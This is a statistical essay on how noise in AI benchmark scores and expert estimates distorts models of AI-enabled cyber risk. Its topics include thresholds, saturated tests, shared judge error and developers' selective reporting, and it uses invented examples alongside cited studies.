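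SaferAI's rule of adding the ranks of the solved tasks removes most of this bias for the invented model. If the model solved its 20 reliable tasks and also task 28, the rule would place it at 21. But the Codex agent had no long run of easy successes to outweigh a lucky one, and solving task 41 alone adds more to the sum than solving the eight easiest tasks together.

AISI's network attacks show how much the result can depend on the number of attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had solved before. With ten attempts at each, the hardest network it solved was Cooling Tower. With one attempt at each, the chance of that result would have been about 30%, with a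 42% chance that it completed only the 32-step attack and a 28% chance that it completed neither. If solving a network required success in nine of ten attempts, neither would count as solved.

A measure with a fixed success rate avoids most of this problem. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. The required success rate is 80%, according to The Decoder.

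### What the experts' estimates are conditioned on

An expert could estimate the harm from a model that scored 65% on a test, or the harm from a model whose true capability is 65%. The answers should be different. Some models that score 65% were lucky, and an estimate for all models with that score should already allow for this. If the estimate is for true capability, the analyst has to make the allowance separately, by averaging the expert's curve over the capabilities that could lie behind the score:

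$$\operatorname{E}[Y \mid W] = \sum_x \operatorname{E}[Y \mid X=x]\, P(X=x \mid W)$$

This assumes that the test error tells the analyst nothing more about harm once true capability is known.

In the constructed example, the attack step has a 25% chance of success with an average model, and the true slope is 0.5. A new model from the same population scores 65%. For an expert's curve, the error variance is the full 62.5, so the reliability ratio is $100/162.5 \approx 0.62$. The model's expected true capability is therefore about 59.2%.

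| Treatment of a score of 65% (all invented) | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| True-capability curve, read at 65% | 32.5% | $13.0 million |
| True-capability curve, averaged over the error | 29.6% | $11.8 million |
| Observed-score curve, read at 65% | 29.6% | $11.8 million |
| Observed-score curve, averaged over the error | 27.8% | $11.1 million |

The two middle rows are correct. In the top row, the analyst ignores the noise, and in the bottom row, the analyst discounts for it twice. All four rows use the same score and assume perfectly accurate experts, so the results differ only because of how the analyst matches the score to the question.

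The question in the Cybench pilot was ambiguous. It asked about the hardest task that the AI model "can solve", although the paper describes the method in terms of tasks that a model could reliably solve. Participants asked whether this meant once or consistently, and whether the model had one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions, but placed real models on the finished curve according to what those models could solve consistently, which fits only some readings of the question.

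The later methodology is clearer. Murray and colleagues told experts that the model solves the named task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and mostly fails at anything harder. The instructions to the AI estimator likewise refer to the hardest task that a model can solve "consistently". These estimates are for reliable ability, while the network's root refers to performance in a single-sample test. An analyst should therefore average the estimates over the possible levels of reliable ability, and the network already accepts probabilities for those levels. If the evidence made task 3 and task 14 equally likely as the Codex agent's level, the analyst could assign 50% to each, and the simulation would average over them.

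Asking experts about reliable ability seems better, because an expert on ransomware has no particular reason to know how much a benchmark score varies between runs, and evaluators can measure that directly. However, few real models match the one the experts had to imagine. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, solved about 99% of the easy Cybench tasks, 50% of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones. The nine-in-ten standard would place it at the end of the easy group, but an attacker who can retry would get a good deal of help from it on harder tasks.

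The experts' estimates probably add more uncertainty to these models than test noise does. In the pilot, their estimates for a model that could solve the whole benchmark ranged from 40% to 65%, a wider gap than any in the table. In the larger study, one expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one factor. More precise benchmark scores would not reduce this uncertainty.

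### Whether experts should judge the total risk directly

Critics of this approach would rather show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them directly to estimate the yearly damage. Experts could then use simulated network attacks, records of what the model did and reports of real incidents, along with benchmark scores. They could also account for reactions that simple multiplication leaves out. For example, criminals may launch many more attacks once an attack becomes profitable, and companies may spend more on defense as their losses grow. The critics add that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, combining their narrow answers with a formula the organizers chose only hides that disagreement.

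Murray and colleagues accept part of this. They write that experts can estimate a broad outcome from implicit knowledge, whereas a detailed breakdown will inevitably miss some ways an attack could happen. They also acknowledge that their models treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. They defend the breakdown because each small question is easier to answer. Unlike an expert's estimate of total damage, it also shows which steps contribute most to the risk, and so where better defenses or further research would help most.

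The critics' point about the evidence is well supported, especially now that Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Giving experts a description of everything known about a model also makes the result less dependent on one noisy score. But the experts must then judge how much of an impressive result was luck, and they may all judge it differently without saying so. Analysts could ask the same experts for both the total and its parts. A large gap between the two answers would suggest that the formula left something out or that the experts had different scenarios in mind.

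## Curved harm functions, thresholds and saturated tests

In the constructed example, each extra point of capability adds 0.5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. A real relationship can't stay linear indefinitely, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. Harm might also accelerate as models improve, or jump when a model becomes able to complete a whole attack.

If harm rises in a straight line with capability, the average harm over a range of possible capabilities equals the harm at the average capability. This is why Berkson error leaves a linear slope unbiased. The two can differ when the relationship is curved. Suppose harm doubles with every 5 points of capability and is $10 million a year at a capability of 50%. If a model is equally likely to be at 45% or 55%, its expected harm is the average of $5 million and $20 million, or $12.5 million a year, which is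 more than the $10 million at its average capability of 50%.

The size of the difference depends on how uncertain true capability remains once the score is known. In the example, assume that capability and error are normally distributed and that the 40 tasks are of typical difficulty, so there is no shared error. The best estimate of a model's capability is then its calibrated score, $c = 50 + 0.76\,(W-50)$, and true capability varies around it with variance

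$$\tau^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)\operatorname{Var}(U)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(U)} = \frac{100 \times 31.25}{131.25} \approx 23.8$$

which is a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

### S-shaped harm curves

A probit model is a common way to keep a probability between 0 and 100%. It sets the chance of success to $\Phi(\alpha+\beta X)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. This gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the chance of success is 50%.

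We can think of an attack as succeeding when a random draw $Z$ from the standard normal distribution falls below $\alpha+\beta X$. True capability is the calibrated score plus a deviation, $X = c + V$, so the attack succeeds when

$$Z - \beta V < \alpha + \beta c$$

The left side is normal with variance $1+\beta^2\tau^2$. Dividing both sides by its standard deviation gives

$$P(\text{success} \mid W) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha+\beta c}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2\tau^2}}\right)$$

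The slope on the calibrated score is therefore $\beta$ divided by $\sqrt{1+\beta^2\tau^2}$. For example, on a steep invented curve with $\beta = 0.2$, the chance of success is 16% at a capability of 45% and 84% at 55%. The square root is 1.40, so the slope falls to 0.143. On average, a model with a calibrated score of 45% then has a 24% chance of success, and one with a score of 55% has a 76% chance.

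The curve is even flatter when plotted against raw scores, because each point of raw score corresponds to only 0.76 points of calibrated score. The rise from 16% to 84% spans 10 points of true capability, 14 points of calibrated score and 18 points of raw score.

Berkson error flattens this curve too. The derivation requires only that true capability is normally distributed around a known number, such as an assigned score. If true capability across a model's deployments has a standard deviation of 6 points around the published score, the slope falls from 0.2 to 0.128. More data would only make the estimate of 0.128 more precise. The flatter curve gives the average chance of success across deployments with a given score, but it understates the effect of one attacker improving their own setup by 5 points.

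The effect is tiny when the curve is shallow. A probit curve that rises by 0.5 percentage points per point of capability where the chance is 25%, like the line in the earlier sections, has a $\beta$ of about 0.016. The formula then divides the slope by only 1.003.

Logistic regression, which uses a similar S-shaped curve, has no exact formula of this kind. Nab and Groenwold note that the ordinary reliability ratio is approximately right if the effect is small to moderate or the measurement error is small. For Berkson error, Oraby and colleagues calculate the probability of the data at each possible exposure and average over the range of exposures in a job. In their simulations, which used the job histories of 813 Canadian participants, this adjustment gave accurate estimates for the group as a whole. None of the methods they tried gave accurate estimates when the analysis compared people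 only with similar people, such as those of similar age and the same sex.

### Harm that accelerates

If harm grows exponentially with capability, $Y = e^{\alpha+\beta X}$, the expected harm at a given score is

$$\operatorname{E}[Y \mid W] = e^{\alpha+\beta c} \times e^{\beta^2\tau^2/2}$$

The first factor is the harm at the expected capability, and the second is always greater than 1. For harm that doubles every 5 points, $\beta$ is 0.139 and the second factor is 1.26. A model with a calibrated score of 50% then has an expected harm of $12.6 million a year, but an analyst who plugged in 50% would report $10 million. If harm doubled only every 10 points, the analyst's estimate would be about 6% too low. The second factor grows quickly with uncertainty, and in the 5-point case doubling τ would raise it from 1.26 to 2.5.

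SaferAI's published cyber results omit this correction because they place each AI model at a single benchmark level. Where harm levels off, the correction lowers the estimate instead of raising it. On the S-shaped curve, plugging in a capability of 55% gives a chance of 84%, while the correct average is 76%.

When τ is the same at every score, the factor is also the same, so the logarithm of harm still follows a straight line with slope $\beta$. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* found the same in simulations, where the curve stayed close to straight on the log scale when Berkson error was the same size at every exposure. When the error varied in size between exposures, the slope at low exposures was more than twice the slope at high ones. When the errors also had shared sources, the ratio rose to between six and eight. An analyst could easily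 have mistaken this for harm levelling off, although the true relationship had no bend.

### Blurred thresholds

Suppose the attack step has a 25% chance of success with any model below a true capability of 60%, and a 75% chance with any model at or above it. In the earlier risk model, expected harm jumps from $10 million to $30 million a year at that point. An analyst who has only scores will see expected harm rise much more gradually.

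| Score (all invented) | Chance that true capability is at least 60% | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 26% | $10.4 million |
| 55% | 10% | 30% | $12.0 million |
| 60% | 31% | 41% | $16.3 million |
| 65% | 61% | 56% | $22.3 million |
| 70% | 86% | 68% | $27.2 million |
| 75% | 97% | 73% | $29.4 million |

Even a model that scores 60% is more likely to be below the threshold than above it, because high scores tend to be partly due to luck. But a model that solves 23 of the 40 tasks (57.5%) still has a 19% chance of being above the threshold, so its expected harm is $13.8 million. An analyst who took the score at face value would report $10 million.

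If the analyst knew Y exactly, the outcomes would fall into two clusters, at 25% and 75%, and it would be obvious that there was a jump, though not where. Estimating Y from small uplift studies would also blur the clusters. Only about two of the twelve models would be above the threshold.

Sorting the models into two groups at a score of 60% doesn't solve the problem. Nearly a quarter of the models above the threshold would land in the low-scoring group, and more than a third of the high-scoring group would really be below the threshold. The groups' average chances of success would differ by about 30 percentage points instead of 50. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error* found the same weakening in a simulated population of a million people, at every strength of the true association tested.

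Measurement error affects where AI companies should set the scores that trigger action in their safety frameworks. If a company wants every model it doesn't act on to have less than about a 5% chance of being dangerous, given its score, it would have to act on scores above 52.5%, about 7 points below the real threshold. About 40% of models would then trigger action, and roughly six in ten of those would be false alarms. With 200 tasks instead of 40, the margin could shrink to less than 4 points.

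Air pollution researchers have a similar problem, because regulators want to know whether pollution is harmless below some level. In *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds*, Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2022), who work at an economic consultancy, simulated deaths among 2 million men in 100 cities. In the simulation, pollution had no effect up to a threshold and raised the death rate steadily above it. They then added classical error to each city's pollution level and compared a model that had the correct threshold with one that had none.

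In one set of simulations, each additional unit of pollution above the threshold raised the death rate by 1%. The test favored the threshold in 99 of 100 runs with the least measurement error, 71 with twice that error and 37 with four times that error. When the effect was 5% per unit, the test succeeded in all 100 runs at every level of error, so noise doesn't always hide a strong threshold. But with the 5% effect and the most error, the best-fitting threshold was too low in 75 runs and correct in only 21. Noise makes some cities with harmful pollution levels appear to be below the threshold, so the harm seems to begin at a lower level than it does.

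Some researchers dispute that measurement error explains why studies of real populations so often find no threshold. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, which argues that error does flatten these curves, quotes opponents who say that smoothing methods can identify thresholds even when the error is relatively extreme. The simulations by Glasgow and colleagues partly support both sides. Their individual smoothed curves often had no threshold-like shape, and some bent the wrong way, but the formal test worked well for strong effects. However, that test was given the right threshold and used data from 100 cities, and an analyst with twelve models would have neither advantage.

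### Saturated tests

So far we have assumed that the error is the same at every level of capability. On a real test the error varies, and near the ends of the scale a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in capability.

In raw percentages, the error looks smaller near the top of the scale. With 40 tasks, the standard error is 7.9 points for a model that scores 50% and only 3.4 points for one that scores 95%. But a gain from 95% to 99% cuts the failure rate by 80%, while a gain from 50% to 54% cuts it by only 8%. Measuring skill as the log-odds of solving a task is one way to allow for this. On that scale, the standard error more than doubles, from 0.32 at a score of 50% to 0.73 at 95%.

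A toy model built on Epoch AI's capability index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, treats a benchmark as a sensor that works well over a limited range. It describes the expected score as an S-shaped function of capability, with one parameter for the benchmark's difficulty and another, $s$, for how steeply scores rise. If $p$ is the score as a fraction, then

$$\text{uncertainty in capability} = \frac{\text{noise in the score}}{s\,p(1-p)}$$

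The denominator is the steepness of the curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, many different capability levels would produce almost the same score. For a hypothetical score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the model's estimate of capability on the index is 161.6 ± 0.75. For a score of 95%, it is 176 ± 4.

These figures are very rough, because the toy model assumes that the noise in the percentage is the same at every score, and real scores tend to scatter less near the ends. From 50% to 95%, $p(1-p)$ falls by a factor of 5.3, so with constant noise the uncertainty rises by the same factor, from 0.75 to 4. If the noise instead shrank as it does in the 40-task test, the uncertainty would rise only to about 1.7. The model is more dependable in the middle of the scale, but saturated scores are less informative under either assumption.

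Test designers can choose where a benchmark is sensitive, but with a fixed number of questions, varying the difficulty to cover a wider range adds noise at each point. A thousand questions of equal difficulty distinguish finely between models near that level and hardly at all between models far above or below it. Psychologists choose questions using item response theory, which describes each one by its difficulty and by how sharply it separates people just above and just below that level.

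A single very hard task can distinguish between models only over an especially narrow range of ability. Zero Energy, the network in AISI's December 2026 report, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so scores went from the test's floor to its ceiling with none in between.

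The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero for 12 successes in 12 runs. But a model with a 78% chance of success would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. The result also sets no upper limit on capability, since a far more capable model would score 100% too. AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards disabled and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A perfect score can't show how much easier these conditions made the task.

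An easier test showed a much smaller gap between the same two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on a set of simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. That gap is 6 points, compared with 100 on AISI's test. An analyst who regressed harm on these scores would get a slope about 17 times as steep with Irregular's test as with AISI's, even though the models and the harm are the same.

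Saturation can also make a straight relationship look curved. If harm rises in direct proportion to skill on the log-odds scale, each point of score between 95% and 99% adds nearly three times as much harm as each point between 90% and 95%. Harm plotted against percentage scores would then appear to accelerate near the ceiling, purely because the test compresses differences between strong models. Random error also varies across the scale, and *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* warns that uneven error can bias an estimate in either direction.

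Measures without a ceiling, such as time and cost, can still distinguish models that score the same on a saturated test. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An analyst could use this difference in a risk model to estimate how many attacks a group with a fixed budget could afford, even though both models have the same measured chance of success.

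### Recovering the shape of a curve

Statisticians have methods for correcting a fitted curve for classical error, but until recently they had tested them mostly on straight-line models. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison for curves organized by STRATOS, an international initiative that develops guidance on statistical methods. One team simulated health data from five known relationships: a J-shape, a straight line, a threshold in the lower half of the data, a threshold in the upper half and a curve that levels off. Three other teams wrote programs to recover the relationships without knowing what they were, so none could tune a method to the right answer.

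Each of the first five datasets had 15,000 people, and 250 of them had a second measurement that the teams could use to estimate the error. The error variance was half the variance of the true exposure, which gives a reliability of 0.67. The organizers then ran the programs on many more datasets, varying the sample size and the amount of error.

*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 23 combinations of methods on 1,500 datasets. The table compares two corrections that use the same type of flexible curve. Regression calibration replaces each measurement with the best estimate of its true value. SIMEX adds extra noise in steps, tracks how the estimate changes and extrapolates back to no noise. This version extrapolates separately for each point on the curve.

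| True shape | Average squared error (× 1,000) with exact exposures | With SIMEX | With regression calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-shape | 5.1 | 5.9 | 85.7 |
| Straight line | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Threshold in the lower half | 1.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Threshold in the upper half | 2.6 | 5.1 | 26.5 |
| Levelling off | 2.1 | 14.1 | 10.3 |

SIMEX did best overall, although the researchers had expected it to come last. Regression calibration did about as well on three of the shapes but badly on the J-shape and the upper threshold. A dangerous capability that only the best AI models have would resemble the upper threshold. Regression calibration did better in Nab and Groenwold's simulations, which used regression models with only a straight-line term. Its median bias was 0.8%, compared with −19% for SIMEX. The better correction therefore depends on the shape of the relationship, which the analyst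 usually doesn't know.

Correcting for measurement error can make the estimate worse. In the first round, Thiébaut and colleagues found that, for the upper threshold, uncorrected curves fitted to the noisy data were closer to the truth than any of the corrected ones. They suggest this may be partly because corrections reduce bias but increase variance. This was only one dataset, so chance may also have contributed.

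The smallest datasets in the comparison had 2,000 people, and Sedki and colleagues leave smaller samples to future work. Twelve models are far too few to distinguish a threshold from a gentle curve. An analyst would have to base the shape on other evidence, such as expert judgment about how an attack works, and try several plausible shapes. The choice of shape can affect the estimate more than measurement noise does. For a model that scores 57.5%, the straight line gives an expected harm of $11.1 million a year, the threshold $13.8 million and the exponential curve that doubles every 5 points $27.8 million, although all three give $10 million at a true capability of 50%.

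## When noise strengthens or reverses the apparent link

Classical error flattens a slope, but a slope fitted to noisy scores is not always a lower bound. Researchers in other fields often assume that it is. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, quote researchers who find "comfort" in classical errors because at worst these errors make an estimated effect too small. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, reviewed 565 articles from leading medical journals and found that this was still the prevailing view, though authors almost never supported it with an analysis.

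van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, include the belief among five myths about measurement error. The flattening is an average over many repetitions of a study, so any one dataset can still give a slope that is too steep. With the twelve invented models, this would happen about one time in twenty. The result also requires that the errors have nothing to do with the outcome and that the regression has no other predictors related to capability.

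Errors can depend on the outcome even when researchers take the measurement first. Van Smeden and colleagues list the opposite belief as another myth and give the example of family history. People with a strong family history of a disease tend to remember it more accurately, and they are also more likely to develop the disease later. Something similar could happen with AI tests if evaluators work harder to bring out the full ability of models they already suspect of being dangerous. The error in a score would then depend on the harm, even though nobody has measured the harm yet.

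### Noise in a control variable

Brakenhoff and colleagues tested the belief that a link estimated from noisy measurements is a lower bound on the true link, using data from 7,395 patients with vascular disease, 1,309 of whom later had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. They treated the recorded measurements as exact, fitted three regressions, and then added random noise to the predictor, to one of the control variables, or to both. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times and averaged the results.

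Noise in the predictor alone always weakened its estimated effect. Noise in the control alone had a different result in each regression.

| Predictor | Control with added noise | Correlation between them | Predictor's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Diastolic blood pressure | 0.65 | Too weak |
| Systolic blood pressure | Ankle-brachial index | −0.17 | Too strong |
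| Thickness of the neck artery wall | Systolic blood pressure | 0.25 | Almost unchanged |

The ankle-brachial index compares blood pressure at the ankle with blood pressure in the arm, and a low value is a sign of narrowed arteries. Patients with a low index had more cardiovascular events and also tended to have higher systolic pressure, so some of the apparent effect of blood pressure was due to narrowed arteries. Each extra 10 mmHg of systolic pressure was associated with an 11% higher rate of events before adjustment, but a 3% higher rate after adjustment for the index, age and sex. Adjusting for a noisy index leaves some of the arteries' effect in the estimate for blood pressure.

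Incomplete adjustment for diastolic pressure had the opposite effect, making systolic pressure look less harmful than it was. This happened because diastolic pressure rises with systolic pressure, but among patients with the same systolic pressure, those with higher diastolic readings had fewer events. When Brakenhoff and colleagues added noise to both systolic pressure and the ankle-brachial index, the combined effect ranged from severely weakening the apparent link to severely exaggerating it.

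### Adding release date to the regression

An analyst who regresses harm on benchmark scores may want to control for each model's release date, because newer models tend to be more capable and other things also change over time, such as attackers' experience with AI. If the scores are noisy, adding the date creates a new problem.

Suppose that in the constructed example, capability and release date have a correlation of 0.8, and release dates have a standard deviation of one year. Capability then rises by 8 points a year on average. Suppose also that date has no effect on harm except through capability. Date accounts for $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the variance in capability, which leaves 36 of the original 100 units among models released at the same time. The test error is unrelated to date, so all 31.25 units of it remain. The reliability ratio of the scores, once the regression holds date fixed,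 is

$$\lambda_D = \frac{36}{36+31.25} = \frac{36}{67.25} \approx 0.54$$

compared with 0.76 without the control. The best estimate of a model's capability is now a weighted average of its score and the typical capability for its release date. If $D$ is the number of years from the average date,

$$\hat X = 0.54\,W + 0.46\,(50 + 8D)$$

Multiplying by the true slope of 0.5 gives the regression that the analyst will find on average:

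$$\hat Y = \text{constant} + 0.27\,W + 1.9\,D$$

The score's slope falls from 0.38 to 0.27, and release date appears to add 1.9 percentage points a year to the chance of a successful attack. This whole apparent effect comes from capability that the test measured badly, but an analyst could easily conclude that attackers are getting better at using AI.

The two mistakes cancel for a model that follows the old trend. A model released a year later with 8 more points of capability should raise the chance by 4 points, and the regression gives $0.27 \times 8 + 1.9 \approx 4$. But if a new model is 20 points more capable than others released at the same time, the regression predicts an increase of 5.4 points instead of 10. The error is largest when capability jumps suddenly, which is also when a risk estimate matters most.

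Leaving the date out doesn't always improve the estimate, because the score's estimated effect would then include the effects of anything else that changed over time. The analyst has to keep the date as a control and correct the score for noise.

The same problem arises when the score itself is the control. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether another feature of a model, such as openly available weights, affects harm after accounting for capability. If that feature is more common among capable models, it will appear to affect harm even when it doesn't. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple linear model that this spurious association grows steadily as the control becomes less reliable. They attribute an earlier apparent finding, that a moderately reliable control could be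 worse than a very unreliable one, to an arbitrary assumption that the exposure and the control were equally reliable.

Testing more models makes the false finding more likely. In the constructed example, release date and harm still have a correlation of about 0.55 after the regression accounts for the score. With twelve models, the date would be statistically significant in a standard test about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 50 models, it would be significant almost every time.

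### Reporting the best of many runs

Developers often run a test many times before they publish a score. Publishing only the highest result inflates the score, just as searching for the best prompt does. Suppose, as before, that differences between runs account for 25 of the 31.25 units of error variance in the example, which gives a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer who ran the 40 tasks ten times and reported the best run would then raise the score by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points.

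If every developer chose the best of ten runs, the inflation would change the intercept and make the line slightly steeper, because the best of ten runs varies less than a single run. If only some developers did this, the slope would change in other ways.

| Who reports the best of ten runs (all invented) | Average fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.38 |
| All developers | 0.44 |
| Developers of models with above-average capability | 0.33 |
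| Developers of models with below-average capability | 0.45 |

When only the stronger models have inflated scores, the range of scores widens but the range of harm doesn't, so the line is flatter. When only the weaker models have inflated scores, perhaps because their developers want to look competitive, the range of scores narrows and the line is steeper. With a precise test, inflating the weaker models' scores could push the slope above its true value of 0.5.

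Inflating every score by the same amount still distorts a risk estimate read from an existing line if that line was fitted to single runs. A score that is 7.7 points too high then raises the predicted chance of a successful attack by 2.9 percentage points. On a test of dangerous capabilities, however, a developer may prefer a low score. Reporting the worst of ten runs would make the model look 7.7 points less capable than it is, so the risk estimate would be too low.

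The choice of an AI judge gives developers another way to raise a score. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best. The simulation used noise estimates from a task in which AI judges rated ideology from 1 to 5, and the expected gain was 0.26 points. About 73% of the noise the developer could exploit came from some judges giving higher ratings overall than others. Averaging over eight prompt wordings with one judge reduced the gain by 12%, using three judges with one wording reduced it by 30%, and using three judges with five wordings reduced it by 46%.

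Singh and colleagues (2025), whose findings Messing summarizes, report that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences, and published only the highest-scoring one. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would still be expected to be about 2 standard deviations above average by luck alone. The variants probably differed in quality, so some of the advantage may have been real.

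Singh and colleagues also found that developers could retract scores from unfavorable runs, and that proprietary models received 61.4% of the comparison data. Access to Arena data improved performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%, with no corresponding gain on other benchmarks. Repeated testing would not remove this gain, because the model does become better at the test. For an analyst estimating harm, the gain is still error if the model is no more useful to an attacker.

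### When the score and the harm measure share an error

So far we have assumed that any noise in the harm measure is unrelated to noise in the score. This assumption may not hold if the same AI judge grades both. Van Smeden and colleagues call such errors dependent and illustrate them with a study in which people report both their exercise and their weight. People who misreport one may well misreport the other.

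Let $V$ be the error in the harm measure and $U$ the error in the score. The covariance of the two measurements is now $\beta\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Cov}(U,V)$. Dividing by the variance of the scores gives

$$b \to \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\,\delta \qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(U,V)}{\operatorname{Var}(U)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average error in the harm measure for each point of error in the score. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the true slope and $\delta$, with more weight on $\delta$ when the scores are less reliable.

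If a judge is too generous to models that write fluently and confidently, it will overestimate both their ability on ordinary tasks and how useful their answers would be to an attacker, so $\delta$ is positive. If the judge instead mistakes fluent writing for safe writing, it will overestimate their ability but underestimate their harm, so $\delta$ is negative.

| Harm error per point of score error, δ (all invented) | Fitted slope, all twelve models | Fitted slope, frontier models |
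|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

The true slope is 0.5 throughout. In the bottom row, the more capable frontier models appear less dangerous only because of the judge. Shared error can also create a link where none exists. With a true slope of zero and a $\delta$ of 1, the frontier models would have a fitted slope of 0.66.

Shared prompts can have the same effect. A model that handles a certain prompt format badly will look weak on the capability test and harmless on the harm test if both use that format. Analysts can avoid most of this error by using different judges, prompts and tasks for the two measurements, but extra runs don't remove it. Wu and colleagues largely did this in their medical study, which compared specialists' ratings of harm with scores on a multiple-choice science test.

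AI judges can lead to wrong conclusions even when they grade only one of the variables, especially if researchers can choose the judges. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues (2025) of hypotheses tested on data labeled by language models. Changing the model, prompt or settings led to a wrong conclusion for 31% of the hypotheses. A dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by deliberately choosing among these options.

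### Significant results from small samples

If researchers publish only statistically significant results, the published estimates of a link will tend to be too large, even when every developer reports honestly and the errors are independent. This is because a small study gives a significant result only if its estimate is large, typically at least two standard errors from zero.

In a 2017 article in *Science*, Eric Loken and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued against the idea that a result must be especially strong if it is statistically significant despite noisy measurements. In an interview about the article, Gelman said that a significant result from a very noisy study is more likely to be an overestimate and can even have the wrong sign.

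In one simulation, the true slope between two variables was 0.15. Researchers fitted a line to exact data, then added noise to both variables and fitted another line. With large samples, the noise weakened the estimate to about 0.12, as expected. With 50 observations, the noisy estimate was larger than the exact one in most of the cases where the noisy result was statistically significant.

Soon after Loken and Gelman's article appeared, Haslbeck objected in *Deconstructing 'Measurement error and the replication crisis'* that adding noise moves the whole distribution of estimates towards zero, whatever the sample size. Loken and Gelman replied by email that their general argument applied only to results selected for statistical significance.

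The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks the comparison was unfair even with that condition. In *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis*, he reran the simulation 10,000 times with 50 observations and found that whichever estimate was required to be significant was usually the larger one. The noisy estimate was larger in 59% of the runs where the noisy result was significant, and the exact estimate was larger in 81% of the runs where the exact result was significant.

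Schimmack then simulated two laboratories that each publish only their own significant results, one with a fairly reliable outcome measure and one with a poor one. The laboratory with the better measure had the larger correlation in only 51% of comparisons. In a later post, *Loken and Gelman's Simulation Is Not a Fair Comparison*, he applied the same selection to exact and noisy data and calculated the average estimates. Both averages were too large in samples of fewer than about 400, but the noisy estimates were never larger on average than the exact ones.

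Gelman rejected this in a reply that Schimmack reproduces, calling Schimmack's summaries of the article inaccurate and asking him to stop commenting. Gelman's 2024 post, *simulation to understand measurement error in regression*, demonstrates the ordinary flattening with simulated data. In a postscript, he cites the 2017 article and repeats that things get more complicated when researchers select for significance.

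Schimmack seems right that the original comparison favored the noisy data, but he found an exception that matters for studies of AI risk. Most of his simulations used correlations, which become weaker when the outcome is noisy. A noisy outcome only makes a slope more variable, so the slope has to be larger to reach significance. When Schimmack simulated slopes and both results were significant, the noisy measure gave the larger slope 90% of the time.

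In *Loken and Gelman are still wrong*, Schimmack also agrees with Loken and Gelman that researchers can't claim the true correlation is stronger than a significant one they observed, because selection may have inflated it. Such inflation might explain why larger studies in criminology don't seem to have much more statistical power than small ones. Gelman, Skardhamar and Aaltonen (2017), in *Type M error might explain Weisburd's Paradox*, suggest that small studies appear powerful only because their published estimates are exaggerated.

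Studies of AI models are often far smaller than these simulations. Suppose researchers have twelve models whose capabilities vary as little as those of the invented frontier models. They test each model once on the 40 tasks and estimate its harm parameter in a small uplift study with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The true slope is 0.5, and dilution reduces the expected estimate to 0.17. With so few models, though, an estimate must be about 0.5 to be significant. Only about one study in ten would reach significance, and about one in twenty of those would have the wrong sign.

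A statistically significant estimate of 0.5 would happen to be correct, because chance had offset the dilution. But if the researchers knew the scores were noisy and corrected for it, they would divide 0.5 by the reliability ratio of 0.34 and get a slope of about 1.5, three times the true value. For a model with 10 more points of capability, the estimated chance of a successful attack would then rise from 25% to 40% instead of 30%, and the expected harm would be $16 million a year instead of $12 million.

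Even with exact capability scores, an estimate would have to be above about 0.8 to be significant, so every significant positive result would exaggerate the link. The main problems are the noisy uplift studies and the small number of models. van Smeden and colleagues note that when reliability is low, a study may need 50 times as many observations to make up for the lost precision. Here that would mean 600 models instead of twelve, far more than the number of frontier models available to test.

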